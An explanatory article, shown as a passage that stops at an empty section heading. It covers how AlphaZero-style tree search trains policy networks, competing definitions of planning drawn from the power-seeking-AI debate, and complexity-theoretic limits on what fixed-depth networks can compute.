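# Explicit tree search and amortized planning in deep reinforcement-learning policies

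## Tree search, policy networks, and training one on the other

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions by trying them and receiving rewards. *Deep* reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions. Much of the best-known work in the field concerns games, and game programs pick their moves in one of two ways. Some use *tree search*, which generates possible sequences of future moves, evaluates where they lead, and compares them. Others run the position through a neural network once and play the move that gets the highest probability.

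The two ways are connected, because researchers often train the network on the output of a search. The trained network can then play well without searching. This is called *amortized planning*, because the computation for planning is done during training and the network needs little computation to choose good moves afterwards. People disagree about whether such a network still plans. The answer matters for arguments about power-seeking AI, which assume systems that make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives. To answer it, we need to know fairly exactly what the search computes and how much of that computation the network learns to do.

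### Policy and value networks

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, used two neural networks. Its *policy network* mapped a position to a probability for each available move. Its *value network* mapped a position to an estimate of who would win. A year later Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, merged the two into a single network with two outputs and called the new program AlphaGo Zero:

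$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position together with its recent history, $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights, $\mathbf{p}$ is the list of move probabilities, and $v$ is a number between −1 (the player to move will lose) and +1 (that player will win). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied nearly the same design to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. In chess, the network assigns probabilities to 4,672 conceivable moves. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

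One run of the network from input to output is a *forward pass*, and it always goes through a fixed number of layers. In the smaller AlphaGo Zero network, the shared trunk has 39 layers, with two more for the policy and three more for the value. A quiet position therefore gets the same amount of computation as a complicated tactical fight. When the network plays without search, it is called the *raw policy*.

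### One simulation of the search

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) grows a tree one line of play at a time. Each node stands for a position and each edge for a move. For every move $a$ from a position $s$, the search keeps a visit count $N(s,a)$, an average value $Q(s,a)$, and the prior probability $P(s,a)$ that the network gave the move when the search first reached $s$.

A single round, called a simulation, starts from the position on the board and follows edges downward. At each node it takes the move with the highest value of $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, where $U$ is an exploration bonus:

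$$U(s,a) = \frac{c\,\sqrt{n}}{1 + N(s,a)}\;P(s,a)$$

The average value $Q$ is larger for moves that have turned out well so far. The bonus is large for moves that have a high prior probability from the network and few visits, and shrinks as the search visits the move more often. The number $n$ is the total number of visits to all the moves from the same position, so a move's bonus slowly grows while the search visits other moves. The constant $c$ sets the weight of exploration relative to value. This rule is known as PUCT.

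Eventually the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, and the search adds it as a new node. One forward pass of the network gives the priors for the moves from that position and the value estimate $v$. The search then backs the estimate up along the path, adding one visit to each edge and updating its $Q$ to the average of all the evaluations that have passed through it. The sign of each evaluation depends on the player to move, since a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. Older MCTS programs evaluated a new position by playing the game out to the end with quick, weak moves. AlphaGo Zero dropped those playouts and uses only the value output.

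AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move of its training games, which took about 0.4 seconds, and AlphaZero ran 800. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero searched only 80 thousand chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the champion program it beat. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and passes the value of the best line up to the root. AlphaZero's MCTS instead averages the evaluations in a subtree. The AlphaZero team argued that averaging suits a neural network because its evaluation errors tend to cancel out, whereas alpha-beta search passes the largest error up to the root.

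The search also needs a *world model* to determine which position follows each move. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the exact rules of each game for this purpose. A later program, MuZero, learns its own model of the game and uses that to search. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to simulate moves, but its network has no access to them during a forward pass.

For example, suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 100 simulations, the moves have 20, 70 and 10 visits. Suppose also that $c = 1$ and that the average values are those in the fourth column.

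| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value $Q$ | Exploration bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.286 | 0.386 |
| B | 0.3 | 70 | 0.34 | 0.042 | 0.382 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.091 | 0.381 |

The network gave A the highest prior, but after 100 simulations B has the most visits, so the program would play B in a competitive game. The sums in the last column are nearly equal, which is typical after many simulations, because each simulation goes to the move with the highest sum and the extra visit then lowers that move's bonus. Simulation 101 would go to A, even though A has the worst average, because its high prior still makes its bonus large enough for an occasional visit.

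### Visit counts as a training target

The visit counts then serve a second purpose. The program turns them into a probability distribution over moves,

$$\pi_a = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a "temperature". At $\tau = 1$ each move gets its share of the visits, so the example gives $\boldsymbol{\pi} = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$. As $\tau$ falls toward zero, all of the probability moves to B.

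To produce training data, the program plays against itself. At every position it runs a search, draws a move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and stores the position with its $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. AlphaGo Zero used $\tau = 1$ for the first 30 moves of each game and a temperature near zero afterwards. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the root so that the search would sometimes try moves the network disliked. When the game ends, each stored position receives the result $z$: +1 if the player to move went on to win, −1 if that player lost and, in AlphaZero, 0 for a draw. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

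$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term, the squared error, pulls the value estimate toward the actual result. The middle term, the *cross-entropy*, pulls the move probabilities toward the search's distribution. The last term keeps the weights small to discourage overfitting. Its constant $c$ is separate from the one in the selection rule.

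For the example position the cross-entropy before training is

$$-(0.2 \ln 0.6 + 0.7 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 1.18 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Zero is out of reach here. The lowest possible value is about 0.80 nats, and the network attains it only when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ exactly. The difference of about 0.37 nats is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The direction of the update is easy to work out as well. Just before the output layer the network has a raw score for each move, and the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to those scores is $\mathbf{p} - \boldsymbol{\pi} = (0.4, -0.4, 0)$. A training step therefore pushes A's score down and B's score up by equal amounts and puts no pressure on C's.

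All positions share the same weights, so the network will rarely fit any single target perfectly. But when the search next reaches a similar position, B starts with a prior nearer 0.7, and simulations previously used to discover B can explore the replies to it. In its first three-day run, AlphaGo Zero repeated this loop of search and training over 4.9 million games, starting from random weights.

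### Search as policy improvement

Silver and colleagues describe MCTS as a "powerful policy improvement operator". Under the standard textbook definition, which *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) adopts, a policy improvement operator turns any policy that is not yet optimal into one whose expected return is at least as high from every state and strictly higher from at least one. In the example, if the $Q$ values are accurate, choosing moves by the network's priors yields 0.19 on average, choosing them in proportion to visits yields 0.29, and always playing B yields 0.34. The search improves the policy, training copies the improvement into the network as closely as possible, and the search then improves on the network's new policy.

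MCTS does not strictly satisfy the definition, however. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample in which the search uses the common shortcut of trying only the most probable moves. Three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so sampling a move from the network has an expected value of 0.2. A search that spends its only two simulations on the two most probable moves misses the third and picks a move worth 0, which is worse than following the network. AlphaZero can fail in a similar way when it has too few simulations to visit every move at the root. The paper's algorithm samples the moves to search in a way that guarantees an improvement, as long as the search values them correctly. Danihelka and colleagues found that AlphaZero works well without this change when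 it has plenty of simulations. The quality of what the network learns therefore depends on how much search went into its targets.

*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) showed that the visit counts approximate the distribution $\mathbf{y}$ that maximises $\mathbf{q}^{\top}\mathbf{y} - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}[\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{y}]$. The first term is the expected value of the move, and the second is a penalty for straying from the network's prior $\mathbf{p}$. The weight $\lambda_N$ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so longer searches depend less on the prior and more on the values estimated during the search.

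### Expert iteration

Like DeepMind, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) also arrived at this loop, which they called *expert iteration*. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, they developed it for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. A slow tree search acts as the expert, and a fast neural network acts as the apprentice. In each round, the apprentice plays games to generate positions, the expert searches those positions, and the apprentice trains on the results. The updated apprentice then guides the expert's next searches. The paper compares the apprentice to quick intuition (System 1 in psychology) and the expert to deliberate reasoning (System 2).

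Its Hex experiments also show why the target is a whole distribution and not just the chosen move. One network learned to predict only the move that the search picked, and another learned to match the full visit distribution, both from the same 100,000 positions. They mispredicted the search's choice about equally often (47.0% and 47.7% of the time, respectively), yet the network trained on the full distribution was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points. A target of (0, 1, 0) in the three-move example would treat A and C as equally wrong, whereas visit counts penalize a near miss less than a blunder, which lets the network concentrate its accuracy on the positions where it matters. With three further batches of data, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search that had taught it, though that search was a plain MCTS with random playouts and no network.

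The apprentice also improved the search. MCTS guided by the apprentice beat plain MCTS in 97% of games, while plain MCTS with twice as many simulations beat the original in only 56%. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) places both expert iteration and AlphaZero within the older method of *policy iteration*, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The textbook version improves a policy by looking one step ahead, while expert iteration and AlphaZero look many steps ahead. In the paper's Hex tests, every search it tried beat the raw network it started from.

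*Elo*, the unit in these comparisons, is a rating scale for players. A player rated $D$ points above an opponent has an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{-D/400})$ per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A 200-point gap means an expected score of about 75% of the available points, and a 500-point gap about 95%. (The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers print the formula with $e$ in place of 10, which would give 62% for a 200-point gap. The 75% in the AlphaGo Zero paper is correct.) Ratings are relative to a pool of opponents, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable unless they are anchored to the same players.

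### Distillation, amortization, and learning from reward alone

Training a network to reproduce the output of a slower process is called *distillation*. The slower process is usually a larger network, but here it is a search. Unusually, the search in AlphaZero itself uses the network being trained.

*Amortization* describes the same process in terms of computation. The search needed about a hundred forward passes to get from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). After training, one pass gives something close to the second distribution. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) built AlphaZero-style players for real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake. They report that the raw policy takes about two milliseconds. With 32 simulations per frame, their system ran at roughly nine frames per second, so even that small search took about 110 milliseconds. Most positions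 in Go or chess never come up twice, so the saving is useful mainly because the network generalizes, giving sensible probabilities for positions that no search ever visited.

*Amortized planning* means planning during training so that the network can later choose a good action without external search. The idea has spread well beyond board games. In robotics, *PlayPolicy* (2026) describes a controller that compares candidate movements inside a learned world model, and a policy that copies the selected ones so that the robot can skip the comparison when it acts. An amortized method can still use search. *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (2019) describes a method that stores the value estimates from past searches in a network and uses that network to make later searches much smaller.

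A *model-free agent* learns from reward, with no separate, built-in world model and usually no search at any stage. Given the three moves above, it would mostly play A, because A has probability 0.6. If games with A tended to end badly, training would lower that probability a little, and if an occasional try at B went well, B's would rise. The agent might well end up near (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), but training never gives it that distribution as a target. As Anthony and colleagues put it, standard deep reinforcement learning relies on the network to discover plans as well as to generalize them. Some agents for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, learned this way, so if they plan, they cannot have learned to do so by copying a search.

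*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) describes an intermediate case, in which a value network is trained without tree search. For each position, the program looks one move ahead, takes the best value the network gives to any of the resulting positions, and trains the network to predict that value for the original position. On Connect Four and a small Hex board, where perfect solvers can measure the error exactly, this produced more accurate values than the paper's AlphaZero baseline. Players that looked one move ahead with those values were competitive with MCTS. These are small games, and the players still use the rules to look one move ahead. Even so, the result shows that strong play is not by itself evidence that a player was trained on tree search.

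A distilled network is trained on the results of a real search, but the training target keeps only a small part of that search. In the example, the hundred simulations built a tree of replies, counter-replies and evaluations, and the target kept three numbers from it. Anthony and colleagues mention, as a practical convenience, that a vector of well under a kilobyte can summarise the plans their expert makes for a position. The loss compares that summary with the network's output and does not depend on how the network produced it. The network could match the targets by recognising kinds of position and recalling which kinds of move tend to work there, or it could compute, somewhere in those 39 layers, what the opponent would do next.

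Muppidi and colleagues assume the first view when they explain AlphaZero to newcomers. They say the network quickly estimates which moves look promising, but "it never actually checks". This is a fair description of the program's parts, since the search does the checking. But neither the architecture nor the loss can establish whether the network also does some checking between its input and its output, or whether removing the search removes the planning too.

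## Definitions of planning and what each requires of a network

People who disagree about whether a raw policy plans often mean different things by the word. Some definitions concern the algorithm a system runs and others concern its behavior, so a network can satisfy one and fail another. Each definition also requires a different experiment to test.

### Agentic planning

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets out a six-premise argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. The argument concerns systems with three properties, one of which is *agentic planning*, meaning that the system uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives and then carries them out. The definition is modeled on human planning, as when someone works out how to get from New York to San Francisco and then goes, or works out the safest way to cut down a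 tree and then cuts it down. In Carlsmith's description, the person uses a model of which actions cause which outcomes to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria.

Even humans may not literally do this, so Carlsmith does not require any particular algorithm. The system only has to do something close enough to the two-part description for that description to predict its behaviour well. Its objectives need not be simple, long-term or written down as a function to maximise. It can plan just one action at a time, and its parts need not be planners themselves. Carlsmith also acknowledges that it may be hard to tell whether a given system qualifies.

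A footnote in Carlsmith's report contrasts planning a trip with pulling your hand off a hot stove, a reaction that looks like a simple if-then rule. Carlsmith concludes that finding if-then rules in a system does not settle whether it plans, because all complex thinking consists of many simple steps. Similarly, evidence that a neural network's individual layers recognise patterns does not rule out that the whole network uses those patterns to work out consequences.

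Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero as agentic planners, but not thermostats or forest fires. These judgments apply to the complete game-playing programs, including their search. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness, another of Carlsmith's three properties, because it models only the Go board. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, plays without tree search and is the closest of Carlsmith's examples to a raw policy. Carlsmith calls it an open question whether AlphaStar does anything close enough to representing long-term consequences and acting in light of them. Writing an excellent business plan does not by itself make a text generator an agentic planner, because it may not be using the plan to choose its own outputs.

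Testing for agentic planning requires deciding which situations the predictions should cover. In ordinary positions, assuming that a raw policy searches would predict its moves fairly well, since DeepMind trained it to match a search. Assuming that it recalls which moves usually work would give much the same predictions. The two assumptions give different predictions when the usual move is wrong, for example after a change in the rules. However, a network that fails such a test might still be planning with a fixed goal or an outdated model that it has no means of updating.

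### Planning as computation on a model

In their standard introductory textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define planning as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. A model is anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. Machado was still teaching this definition at the University of Alberta in 2026. It is broader than Carlsmith's in one way, because it does not require the planner to carry anything out. A program that only generates driving directions is planning in Sutton and Barto's sense, but it is not an agentic planner.

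The definition also covers planning at different times. MCTS is *decision-time planning* because it works out consequences to choose the present move. Sutton and Barto's Dyna-Q agent plans in the background instead. As it explores a maze, it records where each action led. Between real steps, it picks transitions from this record at random and uses them to update its estimates of how good each action is. When it moves, it normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent reached near-optimal performance in about three episodes with 50 of these simulated updates per real step, compared with about 25 episodes without them.

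AlphaZero's training is also planning in this sense, since the search uses the rules of the game to improve the policy, and the trained network is a product of that planning. Running a finished policy is usually not planning, just as following printed directions is not route-finding, so on the plainest reading the raw policy does not plan.

The definition of a model is broad enough to include information in a network's weights about how a move changes the board. If the weights contain such information, a later part of a forward pass could use it to revise preferences formed by an earlier part, which would be planning within a single pass. A researcher would have to look inside the network to find out whether this happens.

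### AlphaGo without its search

The most direct argument about this case took place in the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith's post of reviews that the foundation Open Philanthropy had solicited for its report. Replying to a review by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, Carlsmith had written that a feedforward network (one that passes information from input to output once, as AlphaZero's does) could presumably do whatever humans do when they plan a trip. Garfinkel did not accept this, and proposed comparing AlphaGo with and without its tree search.

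Garfinkel argued that AlphaGo with search simulates the implications of different moves and uses the simulations to reach a better decision. The network by itself does not seem to do this in any sense. With enough training it could play as well as a human, but the underlying cognition would be different. Garfinkel's main reason was that planners can improve their decisions without further learning. A chess player may see an obvious move, keep imagining how the game would go, and settle on something better. AlphaGo's search has a setting for how much of this to do, but its network has no equivalent.

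In the three-move example from the previous section, the network gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose that every evaluation during the search equals the average value in the table, and that untried moves start at zero. A has the most visits after three simulations, but B has the most after ten. The extra simulations therefore change the decision to B, which is the better move. Running the raw policy repeatedly, by contrast, always returns the same probabilities.

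Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, replied that the network might be simulating moves internally. Kokotajlo expected this to happen eventually as networks grow and train for longer, because the simplest circuit that scores highly would be one that simulates. Garfinkel doubted it, but conceded that, in a looser sense of planning, one forward pass could do something roughly equivalent to MCTS. Even then, the number of layers would be a severe limit, because planning usually takes many steps in sequence, and eight layers did not seem nearly enough. Garfinkel concluded that feedforward networks cannot plan in the strict sense, and could plan in the loose sense only with a huge number of layers. Garfinkel used the question mainly to separate different ideas of planning, and thought it had little practical importance in itself because other kinds of network would matter more.

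All of the networks in question have more than eight layers. The policy network in the original AlphaGo had 13. DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero's network in two versions, one with 20 blocks and one with 40. Nearly all of these are residual blocks, which contain two layers each and add their input to their output. Counting the layers that produce the move probabilities, the two versions have 41 and 81 layers.

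Kokotajlo agreed that eight layers seemed too few for serious pondering, and pointed out that humans think for seconds or minutes at about 100 sequential steps per second. At that rate, 41 layers correspond to about 0.4 seconds of human thought and 81 layers to about 0.8. The comparison is rough, since a layer and a step in the brain are different units. It suggests that a forward pass is more like a strong player's first glance than a long think, but could still allow the network to look a few moves ahead. Each layer also does many computations in parallel, so having few layers limits the length of the lines a network can follow more than the number it can consider at once.

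The writer Gwern Branwen argued that a network could capture most of the benefit of a large search without a huge number of layers, because the first few nodes of a search bring most of the gain. A designer can also run the same layers repeatedly to get more sequential steps from the same weights. These points weaken Garfinkel's argument from depth, at least for strong play. They are not evidence that the layers simulate anything, because a network could get the same gain by evaluating positions more accurately without looking ahead.

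### Thinking now and playing better later

Carlsmith then tried to identify the exact disagreement by distinguishing two senses of planning. In Carlsmith's own loose sense, "Joe-planning", a system plans when it runs something like simulations and its output depends on them, at least partly and in the right way. Carlsmith took Garfinkel's strict sense, "Ben-planning", to require that the simulations also leave the system with a different and better policy. One could test for this by giving an agent an input, letting it simulate and respond, and then giving it the same input again. If the agent can do better the second time because of its earlier simulations, it is a planner in the strict sense.

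Garfinkel's original test requires a chess player to make a better move now by thinking for longer, while Carlsmith's version requires the agent to do better next time. AlphaZero with frozen weights and a search tree cleared after every move would pass the original test but fail Carlsmith's version. Giving it more simulations would usually improve the move it is about to make, but when the same position came up again, it would start from the same priors and have to repeat the search. Carlsmith came close to making this point in the same comment, which treats the ability to increase a system's search depth as fairly independent of the distinction between Joe-planning and Ben-planning.

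The exchange therefore contains three criteria:

- *Simulation*: predictions of possible futures help to determine the present action.
- *Thinking time*: more computation improves the present decision, with no further learning.
- *Lasting improvement*: thinking about a problem improves how the system handles it later.

A system can meet any one of these criteria without the others. A forward pass that worked out the opponent's best reply and did nothing more would meet only the simulation criterion. A Go program could meet the thinking-time criterion by running its network on all eight rotations and reflections of the board and averaging the results. It would probably play slightly better than with a single pass, but it need not predict any future move. Dyna-Q meets the criterion of lasting improvement, although it only looks up its estimates when it acts. People generally meet all of the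 criteria, including lasting improvement, since someone who planned a trip yesterday is better placed to plan it today.

We can tell without an experiment that AlphaZero's raw policy fails two of these criteria. It cannot use extra thinking time, because its number of layers is fixed and a second pass repeats the first. With frozen weights, it also cannot improve for next time. Whether it simulates anything remains an open question. *Recurrent* networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, could in principle continue a computation over several steps.

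Carlsmith's report and Carlsmith's comment also define planning differently. Under the report's definition, a system can use any algorithm, as long as treating it as a planner gives the right predictions. The comment's definition requires something like simulations inside the system. A network that chose exactly as a planner would in every situation, without simulating anything, would meet only the report's definition. Carlsmith did say that the definition in the comment was not ideal.

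### Judging planning by behaviour

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) had already considered a similar network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, where they investigated whether recurrent model-free agents trained on Sokoban and other puzzles could plan. They observed that many definitions of planning emphasise the mechanism, explicit look-ahead, over its effect, foresight. They then imagined a deep network that has learned from examples to emulate a planning process "with near-perfect fidelity", and asked whether a definition should really exclude it.

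They responded by defining planning by behaviour, regardless of mechanism, and looked for three properties. A planner should generalize fairly easily to new situations. It is hard to learn a function that gives the value of every chess position, but a search can work out the value of the current one. A planner should also learn from relatively little data, since the rules of chess are often easier to learn than the value of each position. It should also make good use of additional thinking time, especially where a wrong move cannot be undone.

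Guez and colleagues' imaginary network might not do well by these standards. Suppose it is feedforward and emulates a search with 1,600 simulations. If its near-perfect fidelity to that search extends to unfamiliar positions, it generalizes well. But it can't use extra time to do the equivalent of 16,000 simulations. It may also have needed millions of training examples, though data efficiency is a property of how a system learns and is weak evidence of how the finished network chooses a move.

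The strength of this evidence also depends on where the network matches the planner. Sokoban and chess have far too many positions for a network to memorise, so a network that matched a planner in all of them, including unusual ones, would very probably be computing something about the consequences of moves. A match on positions that resemble the training games is much weaker evidence. The behavioural approach works best when the test situations are unlike anything the network has seen, and even then it cannot identify the algorithm.

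### Plans inside the network

Thomas Bush and colleagues, who studied Sokoban agents of this kind in 2025, used a definition that does concern what happens inside the network. An agent plans, in their definition, if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

These conditions need different kinds of evidence. A researcher can test whether a network forms plans by training a *probe*, a simple model that tries to predict future moves from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network might not use it. Showing that a plan influences behaviour requires a *causal intervention*, in which the researcher changes the internal activity and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. If the researcher replaces the route in the network's apparent plan and the agent then follows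 the new route, the plan is probably guiding its actions.

Evaluation is harder to demonstrate. A network could represent its next ten moves and act on them because training made that sequence habitual. To rule this out, a researcher would want to see the network drop a plan because it would lead to a bad outcome. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can never be moved out. If the network's internal plan included pushing a box into a corner, and the plan changed before the agent moved, that would suggest evaluation, particularly if the change depended on information about the corner.

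Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, who examined a similar Sokoban network in 2024, treated whether a network has a plan and whether it searches as separate questions. A network could build one line of future moves and follow it, much as a commuter usually drives home without comparing routes. This would be *look-ahead*, since a representation of future moves shapes the present one, but it would not be tree search, which compares alternatives. It would meet Bush's evaluation condition only if the network also assessed where the line led.

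This distinction matters for a distilled network because the original search compared the alternatives during training, and the network may have kept only the winning line for each kind of position. Carlsmith's two-part description requires the system to *select* actions for their outcomes. It is hard to tell from the definition whether a selection made during training counts, though the emphasis on prediction suggests asking how the network behaves when that selection is no longer a good one.

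### Acting for reasons

Philosophers have approached the matter by asking which artificial systems are agents. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, assumes that there are several forms of agency and argues that reinforcement-learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form. Butlin thinks that those that use a model of the environment to search forward can also reasonably be said to act for reasons. AlphaZero with its search appears to qualify, since it can make a move *because of* what the move is likely to lead to. The raw policy would qualify in a similar way only if it does some forward search between its input and its output, so its status again depends on the simulation criterion.

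The earlier paper *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) gives more weight to how a system learned. It argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning (learning to reproduce given answers) are not. Both kinds learn to produce different outputs for different inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning how useful they are for bringing something else about.

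AlphaZero's network doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its loss is supervised, because the network learns to match the search's visit counts. But the search gives more visits to moves that lead to wins, so the usefulness of moves also shapes the training. A copy trained once on a fixed file of search results would be a clearer case of supervised learning. If the copy ended up with the same weights, then under an account based on training history, one network could count as an agent and the other not, although they would play identically. Such an account may be a sensible way to decide what a system's goals are, but it is not much help in finding out what the network computes when it chooses a move.

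Having a goal may not require planning. Ashton and Franklin (2025) accept in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that model-free agents lack explicit planning mechanisms, but argue that the agents' behaviour is analogous to fast, intuitive human thinking. On this view, evidence that an agent acts intentionally would not show that it plans.

A forum post, *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, discusses a comparison from psychology that pairs model-based learning with goal-directed behaviour and model-free learning with habit. The standard way to tell these apart in animals is to train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness, and see whether the rat still presses. A rat acting out of habit keeps pressing at first, while a goal-directed rat presses less even before it can learn that pressing now brings something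 unpleasant. Experimenters can run a similar test on a game-playing network by changing what counts as success, provided the network can register the change.

### Matching criteria to experiments

Evidence that a network meets one criterion may not show that it meets the others. An agent that improves with extra time might only be averaging out its errors, and a network with a readable plan might never have evaluated any alternatives. The table lists the evidence that would most directly test each criterion.

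| Criterion | What would satisfy it | Kind of experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic planning | Assuming that the system chooses actions for their modelled outcomes predicts its behaviour, including in unfamiliar situations | Change the goal, the rules or the opponent |
| Computation on a model | Some process uses predictions of the environment to produce or improve a policy | Inspect the program. For a bare network, probe for predictions and alter them |
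| Simulation (the loose sense) | Predicted futures partly determine the present action | Alter the internal representation of a future move and observe the choice |
| Thinking time (Garfinkel's strict sense) | Decisions improve with more computation while the weights stay fixed | Add thinking steps before the agent acts |
| Lasting improvement (the strict sense as restated) | Earlier thinking improves later answers to the same problem | Present the same problem twice, with no new outside information |
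| Behavioural planning | The system generalizes, learns from little data and benefits from extra time | Test on new and harder puzzles, restrict the training data and add thinking steps |
| Plans formed, evaluated and used | The network represents future actions, revises them in light of their consequences and acts on them | Combine probes with causal interventions |
| A plan without search | One represented line of future moves guides behaviour | Probe for the line, alter it, and look separately for rejected alternatives |
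| Action for reasons | The system searches forward with a model and acts on the result | Inspect the program, or look for forward search inside the network |

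## What a fixed amount of computation can plan, in theory

Garfinkel and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether a few dozen layers could be enough for planning. Complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, partly answers this by establishing limits on what a network of fixed depth can compute in one forward pass, however well it was trained. Newer theorems show what a policy must know about its environment if it succeeds at many different goals.

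### The limit on fixed depth

Complexity theorists treat Sokoban as an infinite family of puzzles on ever larger grids, and ask how hard it is to tell whether a given puzzle has a solution. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that this problem is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input (as its square or cube, for example), however long the computation takes. "Complete" means that Sokoban is in the class and that every other problem in the class translates into it. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, for chess on boards of any size, deciding who wins from a given position is *EXPTIME-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in exponential time.

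The best-known limit on fixed-depth networks concerns the transformer, the architecture behind language models and some chess networks. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer whose internal numbers have about $\log n$ bits of precision can only solve problems in a low complexity class called *uniform* $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Here $n$ is the number of input tokens (for a board game, perhaps one per square). The class contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are on and compare the count with a fixed number. "Uniform" means that one simple procedure generates the circuit for every input size. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical.

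The argument that no such network can judge Sokoban puzzles of every size then has four steps:

1. A circuit from the class can do everything the transformer does in one pass.
2. A computer with only logarithmic memory can evaluate that circuit, by working through the gates and recomputing values when it needs them again.
3. By the space hierarchy theorem, a classic result from the 1960s, PSPACE contains problems that no computer can solve with logarithmic memory.
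4. Those problems translate into Sokoban, and the translation itself needs little memory because it lays out copies of a few standard components on a grid. A network that judged every Sokoban puzzle correctly would therefore solve them all with logarithmic memory, which contradicts step 3.

For chess, the same argument works with time in place of memory. A computer can run the network in polynomial time, but by the time hierarchy theorem, some problems in EXPTIME take longer.

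Neither argument depends on an unproved conjecture, although many results of this kind do. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal also list Horn satisfiability, which asks whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent, as beyond transformers. A computer can solve that problem in polynomial time, so the claim holds only if uniform $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than the class of all polynomial-time problems, which nobody has proved.

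If engineers design a new network for each board size, with no common procedure for producing them, step 2 fails for Sokoban and chess. The argument then needs the unproved assumption that even these *non-uniform* circuits cannot solve the problem. Researchers are a long way from proving this. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, August 2026) showed that circuits with two layers of threshold gates need nearly $n^3$ wires for one extremely hard problem. A polynomial-size circuit, however, could have $n^{100}$ wires and many more layers.

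The four steps concern evaluating a position, which is a value network's job. A policy only has to choose the next move, and it gets another forward pass after each one. But many moves in Sokoban are irreversible. When only one of two pushes leaves the puzzle solvable, choosing the right one means identifying which resulting position has a solution, so a policy can face the same difficulty as a value network.

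### Boards of one size

None of this limits play on an 8×8 board. Standard chess has a finite number of positions, so a table could in principle hold the best move for every one of them, and a circuit with only two layers of gates could look the move up. The table would need more than $10^{40}$ entries, which would make the circuit impossibly large. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their limits apply only to large enough inputs and that transformers may solve the same problems easily when $n$ is small.

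The hardness proofs are also about the worst case. They use positions constructed so that the pieces or boxes imitate a computer, and such positions need not resemble anything in a real game. A network could misjudge all of these positions and still beat any human. The theorems therefore support Garfinkel's point that depth matters, but they do not show that 41 or 81 layers are too few for good chess or Go. Researchers have to measure how far training can replace search on a board of a given size.

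### Adding steps in sequence

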